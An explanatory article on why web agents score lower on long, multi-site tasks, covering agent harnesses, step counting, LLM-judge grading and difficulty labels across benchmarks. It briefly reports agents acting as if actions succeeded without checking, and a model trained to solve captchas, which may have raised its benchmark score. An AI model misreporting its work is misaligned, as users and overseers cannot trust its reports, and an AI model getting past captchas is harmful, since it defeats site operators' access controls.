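# Why web agents fail more often as tasks involve more websites and more steps

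## How browser agents work and how their tasks are scored

A browser agent, also called a web agent, is an AI model that pursues a goal on websites by observing pages and issuing clicks, keystrokes and navigation commands. People use these agents for errands such as checking whether a shop stocks a shoe in size 9.5, comparing insurance quotes or planning a trip. Agents finish short errands on one site far more reliably than long ones that cross several. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 long web tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 97.8% of the tasks labelled easy and 11.0% of those labelled hard. Some of that drop comes from the agents, but some may come from step limits and grading. Telling these apart requires knowing what happens in a run and how it is scored.

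### The observe-and-act loop

A language model cannot operate a browser by itself, so software called the harness passes it observations, carries out the actions it outputs and stores the history. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for this feature of the Claude models, describes a typical cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of permitted actions (17 in the current version, including clicking, scrolling, typing and taking a screenshot). The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at a given pixel position. The harness performs them, adds the reply and the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. Each round is called an agent step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action, or when the harness reaches its step budget, the maximum number of rounds it allows. The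 full record of observations, actions and final answer is called the trajectory.

Many harnesses send screenshots as observations. Others send text, such as the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's elements that browsers generate for screen readers. Anthropic also offers a browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself.

Take one of the easier *Odysseys* tasks. The user is wondering whether driving this week is a bad idea. The agent has to find four things:

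- the current temperature and conditions in Baltimore, on Google;
- the lowest temperature forecast for Syracuse, New York, over the next seven days, and its date, on the site Wunderground;
- the National Weather Service forecast for Rittman, Ohio, with any active alerts;
- the snowfall amount on the winter forecast graphic of the Weather Service's Mount Holly office.

The user also wants the Ohio page left open, and at the end a short summary of the risk at each place.

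In an imagined run, the first screenshot shows Google's start page. The model outputs commands to click the search box, type a query about Baltimore and press Enter, and the next screenshot shows the temperature. The model then opens Wunderground, searches for Syracuse and scrolls through the forecast. The user asked about seven days, so if the page covers ten, the lowest number on it may be the wrong one. The user also wants to compare the two cities, but the Baltimore temperature is no longer on screen. On the Weather Service site, the agent must find the right small town, look for alerts, and then open Mount Holly in a new tab because the user wanted to keep the current page. The snowfall figure is in a graphic, so a harness that passes only page text to the model could miss it. When the model writes its summary, most of the facts come from pages that are no longer in view.

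The model can carry information between these sites only through its history. If it never wrote down the Syracuse low, it has to find the number in an old screenshot or return to the site. In the weather task, a misread Baltimore temperature does not affect the Ohio lookup. But in another *Odysseys* task, the user wants the current lease price of a Tesla Model 3 and then a Los Angeles rental at about the same monthly price, so an error in the first step makes the model search for rentals at the wrong price. Jang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4, which composed many of the tasks, to make at least 30% of the steps depend on an earlier step's output.

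Errors can also leave no sign in the history. Anthropic warns developers that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and judge the outcome before moving on.

### What counts as a step

If each subtask in the written plan counts as one planned step, the weather task has five: four lookups and a summary. The number of agent steps depends on the model and how the run goes. Two successful *Odysseys* runs took between 12 and 20 agent steps for each planned step. GPT-5.4 took 74 agent steps to find a green dress, find matching shoes, check a T-shirt printer's shipping terms and report back. Opus 4.6 took 50 to look into two yoga studios, pick a YouTube video and make a recommendation.

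In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps agents take per subgoal, using desktop applications rather than websites. Their 305 tasks contain 9.2 subgoals on average, each dependent on the ones before it. GPT-5.6-Sol took 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, and MiniMax M3 took 21.2. At those rates, a task with nine subgoals could take GPT-5.6-Sol about 45 steps and MiniMax M3 about 190. Even a model as strong as Claude Opus 5 at one point took 59 steps unrelated to the goal, in a run where it completed every subgoal.

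An agent can take several actions in one step. In the *Odysseys* tests, GPT-5.4 returned an average of 2.03 actions per model call, and once as many as 24, while Opus 4.6 always returned one. The paper defines a step as one model call, but Jang and colleagues write on the project's website that steps need not correspond to calls. If the paper's definition holds, a limit of 100 steps allowed about 200 actions for GPT-5.4 and 100 for Opus 4.6. Batching actions saves time, but the agent acts without a fresh look at the page. For that reason, Anthropic tells developers to run each batch in order and stop at the first failure.

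The time a person takes to do a task measures its length independently of the agent. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) collected 850 recordings of people doing desktop tasks, totalling 166 hours, or a little under 12 minutes each on average. The median task involved 121 recorded steps. On *Odysseys*, Opus 4.6 needed about 30 minutes and $2.50 for 100 steps. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an agent can be slower than a person even when it takes a similar number of steps.

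Domain spread is the number of different websites a task requires. The weather task has a domain spread of three, since both Weather Service pages belong to weather.gov. A task can also be long without having many planned steps or many kinds of site. In one *Odysseys* task, the user wants a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York knee surgeons, each with a verified profile page. The plan is short, but its central step repeats ten times, and GPT-5.4 took 93 agent steps. The number of parallel items, here ten, is the task's fan-out. *Odysseys* bases its easy, medium and hard labels on planned steps and domain spread, so agent steps and fan-out don't directly affect the label.

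### Live sites, sandboxes and rubrics

In *Odysseys*, the agent controls Chrome on a virtual machine and visits live websites. Sandboxed benchmarks such as WebArena instead use copies of websites that the researchers host themselves. The researchers control what the pages contain, and a script can check the result by inspecting the final page's address, a record in the site's database, or the contents of a file. Such scripts are accurate where someone can write them. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of desktop tasks, human annotators and two automatic graders assessed the same 120 completed runs. Scripts that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, while an LLM judge, a language model working through the same checklist, matched it on 95.

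Nobody can write such a script for Wunderground's database, and the correct temperature in Baltimore changes by the hour. Live benchmarks therefore rely on LLM judges, which grade each run from its trajectory.

The simplest grade, pass or fail for the whole task, gives the same score to an agent that gets three places right but misreads the snowfall and to one that never opened a page. Jang and colleagues instead split each task into separately checked requirements called rubric items, with 3 to 12 per task and an average of 6.1. In the weather task, one item is the seven-day Syracuse low from Wunderground and another is the snowfall figure from the Mount Holly graphic. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judges each item a success or failure. For each judgment, it receives the user's task, that one requirement, a note on how to verify it, the action history and all the screenshots.

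If a task has m items with results r₁ to rₘ, each 1 or 0, its averaged rubric score is (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m. The task counts as perfect only if every result is 1, and the perfect rate is the share of tasks that are perfect. If the weather task had six items and the agent missed only the snowfall, its averaged score would be 83%, but it would not count as perfect. Each additional item gives the agent another way to fall short of perfect, so the perfect rate is harsher on tasks with longer checklists.

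Smaller scoring rules also matter. Under Jang and colleagues' rules, an item passes if any step in the trajectory satisfies it, so an agent could get credit for a tab it opened and later closed by mistake. Their judge must also report failure when a captcha or an access block stops the agent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead scores such cases separately for process, meaning how well the agent carried out each part, and outcome. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can earn full marks for process but still fail on outcome because the user got nothing. An agent has more chances to be blocked on a five-site task than on a one-site task, so the way blocks are scored affects multi-site results more.

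### How far the grades can be trusted

LLM judges make mistakes on web tasks of every length. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared their verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 web-agent runs. No judge reached 70% precision, meaning that experts had labeled as failures more than 30% of the runs each judge passed.

Long runs also make it harder to give the judge all the relevant evidence. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge receives the agent's final answer and, by default, at most the last 30 screenshots, so on a 90-step run of the weather task it might receive no screenshots for Baltimore. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced WebJudge, which extracts key points from the task and scores every screenshot for relevance. It then gives a single verdict on the entire task based on the most relevant screenshots and the action history, so it is also a whole-trajectory judge.

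Jang and colleagues compared WebJudge with their own rubric judge on 120 human-annotated Opus 4.6 trajectories. Their main statistic is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement rate for chance. If two graders agree on a share p of cases, and would agree on a share c by chance given how often each gives a "pass", then kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement was roughly 50% here, and at exactly 50%, a raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

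| Grading method | Kappa | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, one verdict per trajectory | 0.508 | 75.2% | 84.2% | 69.6% |
| Rubric judge, task passes if every item does | 0.849 | 92.6% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Rubric judge, item by item | 0.788 | 92.3% | 93.9% | 96.0% |

WebJudge disagreed with the human verdict on about 30 of the 120 runs, while the task-level rubric score disagreed with it on about 9. WebJudge marked as failures about 30% of the runs that people considered successful.

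This is good evidence for using rubrics on long tasks, but the annotators scored each run against the same checklist that the rubric judge used, while WebJudge relied on its own interpretation of the task. Part of the gap between the two judges may therefore reflect different definitions of success rather than a difference in accuracy.

The comparison also does not establish that grading gets worse as runs get longer, because it contains no short runs. Jang and colleagues say that grading does get worse, and one pair of results supports this. WebJudge originally agreed with people on 85.7% of runs from Online-Mind2Web, an earlier benchmark with shorter tasks, and on 75.2% of runs from *Odysseys*. But when Rosset and colleagues retested WebJudge on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs, with a small agent and new annotators, its accuracy was 64% and its kappa 0.26. On a second set of 140 runs, kappa was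 0.44. WebJudge thus did worse on these tasks than on the long ones. In the Online-Mind2Web retest, it passed 40% of the failed runs and missed only 12% of the successes. This reversed the direction of its errors, so no single correction would fix its scores. Human judgments are not a fixed standard either, since the annotators in the retest agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57.

*AgentHorizon* gives clearer evidence about the effect of length, because all its runs are long. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the trajectory, reached 80.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on the harder part of the collection and 92.6% on the easier part. Lù and colleagues selected the harder part by how often three other models misjudged its runs. The median run had 122 steps in that part and 118 in the easier one, so step count evidently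 had little to do with what made a run hard to grade. The failures in this collection are near misses, such as a logo with a pentagon where the user wanted a triangle, and catching one depends on finding the right moment in the record. In one of their tests, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than chance.

It seems more plausible that long runs hurt judges when the deciding evidence gets lost among the screenshots, and that narrower questions help. Rosset and colleagues built a judge that selects the most relevant screenshots separately for each criterion, and its kappa with human outcome labels was 0.64 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. With the same underlying model, WebJudge reached only 0.33 and 0.31. In *OSWorld-Pro*, where trajectories can run to hundreds of steps, the best judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent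 had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer.

The choice of judge can change which agent ranks higher. On the full set of *Odysseys* runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.0% under WebJudge to GPT-5.4's 21.5%, but GPT-5.4 had the higher perfect rate, at 33.5% to Sonnet's 31.0%.

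## How benchmarks decide that a task is hard

Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower on the hard *Odysseys* tasks than on the easy ones, but the meaning of that gap depends on how the benchmark defines difficulty. Jang and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many steps were planned and how widely they spread across domains. Other researchers count the actions a person needs, rate several features of each task separately, or measure how long people take. These methods often give different results.

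### The Odysseys rule

In their paper, Jang and colleagues define an easy task as one with at most 5 steps and fewer than 3 domains. A medium task has 6 to 8 steps or at least 4 domains, and a hard task exceeds both thresholds. On the project's website, Jang and colleagues instead allow an easy task up to 3 domains. Four invented tasks show where the wording leaves gaps:

| Invented task | Planned steps | Websites | Paper's version | Website's version |
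|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a tent's price at two shops and name the cheaper one | 3 | 2 | Easy | Easy |
| Pick a film on a review site, find a showing and its ticket price on a cinema's site, find a restaurant in an online guide, write up the plan | 5 | 3 | No label | Easy |
| Open a recipe, add its eight ingredients to a supermarket basket, report the total | 10 | 2 | No label | No label |
| Plan a weekend away, with two lookups each on sites for trains, hotels, museums, restaurants and weather | 10 | 5 | Hard, also medium | Hard, also medium |

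The film task has one site too many to meet the paper's definition of easy, and too few steps and sites for medium. The grocery task has too many steps for easy or medium and too few sites for hard, so neither version covers it. Its step count also depends on how someone writes the plan. If "add the eight ingredients" counts as one step, the task has three steps and becomes easy, although the agent has the same amount of work to do. The weekend trip is hard, but it also meets the definition of medium because it uses at least four sites.

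Most likely, Jang and colleagues meant easy tasks to have few steps and few sites, hard tasks to have many of both, and medium tasks to cover everything else. On that reading, a task on one or two sites can never be hard, however many steps it takes. Hard tasks always combine more steps with more sites, so one cannot tell from a low score on them which of the two caused the failures.

The published examples don't quite fit either version. The weather task is labeled easy but uses three sites including Google, which is over the paper's limit. In another easy task, the user wants a Brussels sprouts recipe found through Google, a Dutch oven from Le Creuset and a YouTube video about dishwashers, which makes four sites with Google and three without. Only the website's limit of three fits both tasks, and only if Google isn't counted. Even then, the Tesla task is hard to explain. The user wants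 the lease price, the matching rental on Zillow, some trailers on Craigslist as a cheap place to live, and a comparison. That looks like four steps on two or three sites, yet the task is labeled medium. Jang and colleagues say that the levels only roughly track steps and domains.

### Where the 200 tasks came from

The labels may be imprecise because of how Jang and colleagues made the tasks. They recruited 248 people in the US and UK to describe stretches of their own Chrome history as tasks. This produced 2,380 "journeys", most of them short. A language model and then the researchers screened these for accuracy and feasibility, leaving 696.

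To build longer tasks, the researchers grouped related journeys by topic, gave GPT-5.4 between 12 and 24 at a time, and asked it to combine some of them into one task across at least two sites. Each request specified an exact number of steps and a difficulty level. The paper's sample request asks for a hard task with 6 steps, but the rule requires hard tasks to have more than 8. So for some tasks, the label may reflect the difficulty the researchers requested rather than a count made afterwards. A model later rewrote every prompt and regenerated its list of steps, which could also have changed the count. This process produced 90 tasks, and the researchers wrote another 30 based on their own queries.

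The other 80 came from a separate pipeline that produced only hard tasks. GPT-5.4 had to either expand each journey into work that would plausibly take hours or reject it. A price lookup at one New York bagel shop could become a comparison of several popular shops. The researchers told it to include explicit counts, such as how many items to compare, but set no number of steps or sites. GPT-5.4 then rejected any results it judged too short, vague or artificial, which left 567 candidates. The researchers picked the 80 that best matched the kind of hard task they wanted. An earlier draft by Jang, Koh and colleagues describes a benchmark of 120 tasks, so they apparently added these 80 later.

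If all 80 kept their hard label, the first 120 tasks include all 45 easy tasks, all 46 medium tasks and only 29 of the 109 hard ones. The other 73% of the hard tasks come from the second pipeline and are also longer. The first pipeline strings different errands together, while the second tends to expand one errand into a comparison of many items, so the second pipeline's tasks probably have more fan-out. Comparing medium with hard tasks therefore largely means comparing two ways of writing tasks.

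A rough calculation suggests that the older hard tasks were about as difficult for Opus 4.6 as the generated ones, so a task's origin alone does not explain the low scores. The model fully completed 12 of the 109 hard tasks within 100 steps. It completed about 10% of the 76 generated tasks, or 7 or 8, which leaves 4 or 5 of the 33 older ones. These numbers are small and may come from separate runs.

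### Counting a person's actions

Online-Mind2Web, the 300-task benchmark from *An Illusion of Progress?*, sorts tasks by difficulty according to the number of steps a human annotator needed, called the reference length. The 83 easy tasks have up to 5 steps, the 143 medium tasks have 6 to 10, and the 74 hard tasks have 11 or more.

These steps are single actions such as clicks, not planned steps. A person would probably need more than ten actions for the weather task, so it would be hard here, although it is easy in *Odysseys*.

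Counting actions has some advantages over counting planned steps. The count reflects the site's design, so the same purchase can be rated medium at one shop and hard at another. It also rises with the number of items to check, because opening ten profiles takes more clicks than opening one. Because each Online-Mind2Web task stays on a single site, the benchmark's difficulty levels differ in task length but not in the number of websites involved.

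A test with a deliberately simple agent suggests that the levels do reflect difficulty. The agent made one Google search, opened one result and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. In a sample of 100 tasks, it solved nearly 50% of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Tasks with a longer reference length evidently offer fewer shortcuts. But reference length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because annotators had taken at least six steps on the medium tasks that the agent solved with a search and a click.

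The reference length also does not predict how long an agent's run will be. On the tasks it solved, OpenAI's agent Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the annotators.

### Rating seven kinds of difficulty

A count of actions treats clicking a link and reading a crowded chart as equally hard. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead rates tasks separately on seven dimensions of difficulty. For each task, a pipeline of AI agents sets every dimension to a low, middle or high level, then generates a small self-contained website. The table shows how often a strong and a weak model succeeded at the lowest and highest level of each dimension.

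| Dimension | What the highest level involves | Gemini 3 Pro, low → high | GPT-5 Nano, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump depth | 6 or more moves between pages | 86.5% → 60.2% | 61.8% → 5.6% |
| Jump breadth | 6 or more options to weigh on one page | 84.8% → 51.2% | 59.2% → 7.4% |
| Page interaction | 6 or more actions on a page, such as a complex form | 84.0% → 65.0% | 61.5% → 3.0% |
| Visual complexity | Reasoning across several charts or images | 90.8% → 55.8% | 50.1% → 12.6% |
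| Information complexity | Key facts buried in long documents | 84.7% → 53.2% | 47.2% → 9.9% |
| Reasoning and calculation | Multi-step reasoning or optimisation | 91.4% → 58.3% | 51.2% → 6.4% |
| Risk factor | Irreversible actions without an obvious warning | 80.6% → 23.1% | 40.3% → 0.0% |

Jump depth is the closest of these dimensions to task length. It affected Gemini 3 Pro less than any other dimension except page interaction, which might mean that strong models handle length better than charts or calculations. GPT-5 Nano's results are little evidence either way, because it failed nearly every task at the highest levels. Gemini 3 Pro's largest drop was on risk, but that result is based on only 13 high-risk tasks.

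The dimensions also tend to rise together. Their average correlation is 0.495, and jump depth and reasoning correlate at 0.754. The falling scores therefore don't establish Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that each dimension independently adds to difficulty. If only reasoning were hard for agents, scores would still fall as jump depth rose, because tasks with more page moves also tend to need more reasoning. Separating the two effects would take tasks that differ in one dimension and match in the others.

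The correlation comes partly from the rules for the three tiers. A Level 1 task has at most two dimensions rated middle and none rated high. Level 2 needs at least two middle ratings and allows one high rating. Level 3 needs at least two high and two middle ratings. A task with two middle and five low ratings therefore fits both Level 1 and Level 2, and one with seven high ratings fits no level. These flaws matter less here than in *Odysseys*, because Yuan and colleagues choose the tier first and have a model design a task to fit it.

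A task on a single website can be hard. In one Level 3 task, the agent has to book a wedding venue for 80 guests. It must compare a colour-coded price calendar with a chart of when the white roses bloom, find the one Saturday that suits both, make the booking and report the total cost. The written solution has 17 steps across eight pages. Because all the pages are on one site, the task could not count as hard under the *Odysseys* rule.

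*WebForge* cannot show what happens when a task involves more websites, since each of its tasks uses only one. It also limits task length, because Yuan and colleagues kept only the 934 of 1,260 tasks that an agent could complete within 50 actions by following the written solution.

### Counting difficult page elements

In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the complex actions an agent has to take on each task's web pages, such as dragging a map or choosing a range of dates, and the items that need visual understanding, such as a value on a chart. Their 420 tasks each use between 2 and 14 real websites. The average task has seven complex actions and four visual items.

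They combine these into two measures. If a task's scoring rubric has A checks on complex actions and V checks on visual items, its raw-sum complexity is A + V. Its normalized complexity is A/Aₘₐₓ + V/Vₘₐₓ, where Aₘₐₓ and Vₘₐₓ are the largest counts for any task in the benchmark. Normalized complexity lies between 0 and 2.

Suppose the largest number of complex actions in any task is 20 and the largest number of visual items is 15. A task with nine complex actions and two visual items has a raw sum of 11 and a normalized complexity of 0.58. A task with two complex actions and nine visual items has the same raw sum but a normalized complexity of 0.70. Normalizing gives visual items more weight because tasks contain fewer of them, whether or not they are harder for agents.

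Neither measure predicted scores well. Xu and colleagues found high-scoring and low-scoring tasks across the whole range of complexity, and concluded that the kind of element matters more than the number. Agents scored zero on reading values from charts and 0.110 out of 1 on selecting date ranges, so one such element could make an otherwise simple task hard. Their conclusion is plausible, but scores were low throughout (the best agent fully completed 8% of tasks), so complex tasks could not score much lower than simple ones.

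*CAP* also shows that the number of websites in a task reflects complexity as well as distance. This number correlates with both complexity measures at about 0.49, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in each. Tasks with four sites tend to have more awkward page elements than tasks with two, and might be harder for that reason alone. Each count above four has ten tasks or fewer, which is too few to tell whether this trend continues.

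For each task, Xu and colleagues also recorded a dependency graph of how information passes from one site to the next, but their complexity measures don't use this graph. Two tasks with the same elements therefore get the same complexity, even if one consists of independent lookups and the other of lookups that depend on one another.

Two other benchmarks also grade tasks by their content. *ComponentBench* (2026) rates tasks on individual page components along seven axes and records page features such as layout and clutter. *EntWorld* (2026), which covers business software, scores each task with a weighted sum of features such as the complexity of the database query behind it. This score replaces subjective ratings, but people still have to choose the weights, and a task with a complicated query can still be simple to carry out in a browser.

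### Timing people

Human completion time reflects all these features, to the extent that they slow people down. It also reflects the extra work when a single step in a written plan requires visiting many pages. The instructions for human testers in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) warn that some tasks are easy to plan but extremely tedious, because they require visiting perhaps hundreds of pages.

Time and step counts can rank tasks differently. *OS-Omni* (2026) measured both for people working on five operating systems. Its Android tasks took the fewest steps, 46 on average, but lasted 207 seconds, while its macOS tasks took the most steps, 89, but lasted only 165 seconds. Step counts leave out the time people spend waiting for apps to open and checking results.

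Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so researchers sometimes estimate the time instead. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that its tasks take about three hours each, based on the edit history of one finished document per task. The history records edits only about every three minutes, and the people working on these documents were also using them to debug the benchmark's grading.

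The larger problem is that people and agents find different things hard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, found that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested this more directly by changing the web pages while keeping the tasks the same. The changes raised people's median time by 8% in one condition and 23% in another, but reduced agents' success much more than people's. A difficulty label based on human time would hardly have changed, even though the tasks had become much harder for agents.

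A web task and a programming task that each take a person an hour may also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the best models' horizons in March 2025 were about 50 times shorter for operating websites and computers than for fields such as software and mathematics. Models have improved greatly since, but METR still warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons vary greatly between fields.

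### Labels set before and after testing

The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Dependencies between steps | Fan-out | Kind of page element | When researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Odysseys* | Requested for composed tasks, but not counted | Only if the plan lists each item | Ignored | While making the task |
| Online-Mind2Web | Ignored | Adds actions | Ignored | Before testing agents |
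| *WebForge* | Partly, under reasoning | Partly, but six pages or options already count as high | Rated in broad groups | Before building the task |
| *CAP* | Recorded, but not counted | Only if the rubric lists each item | Listed, but all weigh the same within a type | From the rubric, independently of agents' scores |
| Human time | Only as far as they slow people down | Adds time | Only as far as it slows people down | Usually before testing agents |

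Researchers can also test an agent first and label a task as hard if the agent fails it. These labels reflect whatever makes tasks difficult for that agent, including factors nobody thought to count. But researchers can't use them to explain why agents fail, because the labels are based on those failures.

Measuring difficulty by the length of an agent's runs has a similar problem. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that one agent averaged 8.0 steps per task on the WebVoyager benchmark, 11.5 on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop, a benchmark of shopping tasks. The agent also succeeded less often on the last two, and the paper concludes that they are harder and demand longer sequences of actions. However, the averages include failed runs. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, three of the six agents took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, mainly because they repeated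 actions or ran into unexpected pop-ups. Some of the extra steps on the harder benchmarks may therefore result from failure rather than cause it.

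## How scores differ between short, long and multi-site tasks

All eight models that Jang and colleagues tested on *Odysseys* completed a smaller share of the hard tasks than of the easy ones. Other benchmarks vary task length or the number of websites in different ways, and the decline is clearer in some than in others.

### Odysseys by difficulty level

Jang and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, with a budget of 100 agent steps per run. Models with adjustable reasoning effort used the highest setting. The table gives each model's perfect rate.

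| Model | All 200 tasks | Easy (45) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.5% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.7% | 28.9% | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.5% | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.5% | 24.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
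| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.6 completed 44 easy tasks, 33 medium tasks and 12 of the 109 hard tasks. Given that sample size, its true success rate on hard tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%, but even 18% is far below its rate on medium tasks. The three strongest models all drop more from medium to hard than from easy to medium. The source of the tasks also changes between medium and hard, since a separate pipeline generated 80 of the hard ones.

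The effect of length is harder to see in the weaker models' scores, because these models also fail most of the easy tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini completed ten easy tasks and nine medium ones, so whatever stops it is already present in short tasks. On the hard tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B completed five and GPT-5.4 completed four, but a difference of one task means very little.

The decline is smaller when scores include partial credit. On hard tasks, Opus 4.6 satisfied 53.2% of the rubric items on average, and GPT-5.4 satisfied 33.8%. Their averages over all 200 tasks were 68.9% and 55.4%, which implies about 88% and 81% on the easy and medium tasks combined. Opus 4.6's average score therefore fell by about 35 points from those tasks to the hard ones, while its perfect rate fell by about 74 points, from 85% to 11%.

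Longer checklists probably don't explain why the perfect rate fell so much further. The 80 generated hard tasks have 5 to 7 rubric items each, close to the benchmark's average of 6.1. But a single item in a hard task can require many more lookups, which makes the grading stricter. An item in an easy task might only require checking whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green. In one hard task, the user wants to visit all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, and one item requires an itinerary with an official game date and matchup for every stadium, so an agent that finds only 29 of them fails the item.

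The step limit also lowers the scores on hard tasks. Opus 4.6 used all 100 steps in 78 runs, or 39% of the tasks. Since it failed 111 tasks, at least 33 of its failures happened before it reached the limit, but many of the others might have succeeded with more steps. In a separate test with 200 steps, its perfect rate on the whole benchmark rose to 76.5%. The limit constrained GPT-5.4 less. It used 64 steps on average, compared with 81 for Opus 4.6, partly because it can take several actions in one step.

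### Later Odysseys results

As of May 2026, Jang and colleagues still listed 44.5% as the best result on the project's website. A small model trained specifically to operate devices has since scored higher. In the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), the Venus Team at the Chinese company Ant Group reports a perfect rate of 66.3% and an averaged rubric score of 80.4% for the 27-billion-parameter UI-Venus-2-27B. The 9-billion-parameter version reached 62.0% and 77.3%. The team built them from the general models Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have perfect rates of only 18.5% and 13.5%.

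The overall score is enough to show that UI-Venus-2-27B did much better on hard tasks than Opus 4.6 had done with 100 steps. Its perfect rate of 66.3% corresponds to about 133 tasks. Only 91 tasks are easy or medium, so at least 42 of the tasks it completed were hard, which is 38% of all hard tasks. The share is higher if the model failed any of the easy or medium tasks.

It is less certain that this model is the better agent. The Venus Team used the same judge as Jang and colleagues and says it followed the official protocol, but it reports no step limit for its *Odysseys* results. With 200 steps, Opus 4.6 did better than UI-Venus-2-27B. The Venus Team also trained its models to solve captchas. On the team's own captcha test, the larger model scored 79.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 16.0%. The *Odysseys* judge fails any item that a captcha prevents the agent from completing, so some of the improvement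 may come from getting past captchas rather than handling long tasks better.

### One website or two

Hard *Odysseys* tasks have both more steps and more websites than easy ones. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to varying only the number of websites in *GTA*. They collected pages from more than 50 sites, picked pairs of related pages, and had GPT-5.1 write questions that require information from both. The two pages come from the same website in single-site tasks and from different websites in two-site tasks, so both kinds of task involve combining facts from separate pages. In one single-site task, for example, the agent has to add up the prices of two pairs of football boots from Under Armour and say which pair has the higher customer rating.

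The researchers generated 5,000 single-site tasks and 600 two-site tasks. The two-site tasks used five health websites and three finance websites. The agent was Browser Use, an open-source harness, running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Websites | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic and WebMD | 12.5% |
| CDC and WebMD | 8.2% |
| Drugs.com and CVS Health | 4.2% |
| CDC alone | 8.2% |
| NIH alone | 6.0% |
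| Single sites in general | Often below 20–30% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that two-site tasks are substantially harder. They suggest that the agent has to adjust to a new layout and new terminology on the second site, whereas on a single site it can keep using what it has learned. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the general figure for single sites covers shops, sports sites and many others, while the three pairs are all medical. A fairer test would compare each pair with the same two sites used separately. The agent succeeded on 8.2% of tasks for the CDC, the US public health agency, both alone and when paired with WebMD. The third pair fits the researchers' conclusion better, because it includes CVS Health, where the agent did moderately well on single-site tasks.

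These percentages also come from small numbers of tasks. The paper reports 600 two-site tasks in total but no count for each pair. If the tasks were spread evenly over the 13 possible pairs, each made up of two health sites or two finance sites, each pair would have about 46 tasks. The three results would then be about six, four and two successes, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could change their order.

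Errors in the tasks limit how high scores can go. Human checkers agreed with the official answer in 87 of 100 sampled tasks, so about one answer in eight may be wrong. People scored 85% on the benchmark, close to that limit and far above the agent.

Newer models seem to have much less trouble with a second website by itself. Jang and colleagues rejected composed tasks that used fewer than two sites, so many of the easy *Odysseys* tasks involve more than one site, and the weather task uses three. Opus 4.6 completed all but one of the easy tasks, so moving between two or three sites cannot be a serious obstacle for it when the work on each site is short.

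### Tasks that all cross websites

Every task in *CAP* uses more than one website, and the average is three. Xu and colleagues had a language model propose ways for information to flow from one site to the next. They scored agents on a fixed set of 198 of the 420 tasks. In November and December 2025, they tested five commercial browser agents, and they also ran Browser Use with three different models and a limit of 50 steps. Twelve computer science graduate students provided a human baseline, with up to an hour for each task.

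| System | Success rate | Partial completion | Complex actions | Visual items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 8.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Fellou | 7.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Comet | 6.0% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| Genspark | 5.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 21.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Dia | 4.0% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| Browser Use with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.9% | 25.0% | 33.7% | 34.2% |
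| Browser Use with GPT-5 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Humans | 10.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% |

A task counts as a success only if the agent passes every check. The last two columns give the share of individual checks passed for complex actions and for visual items.

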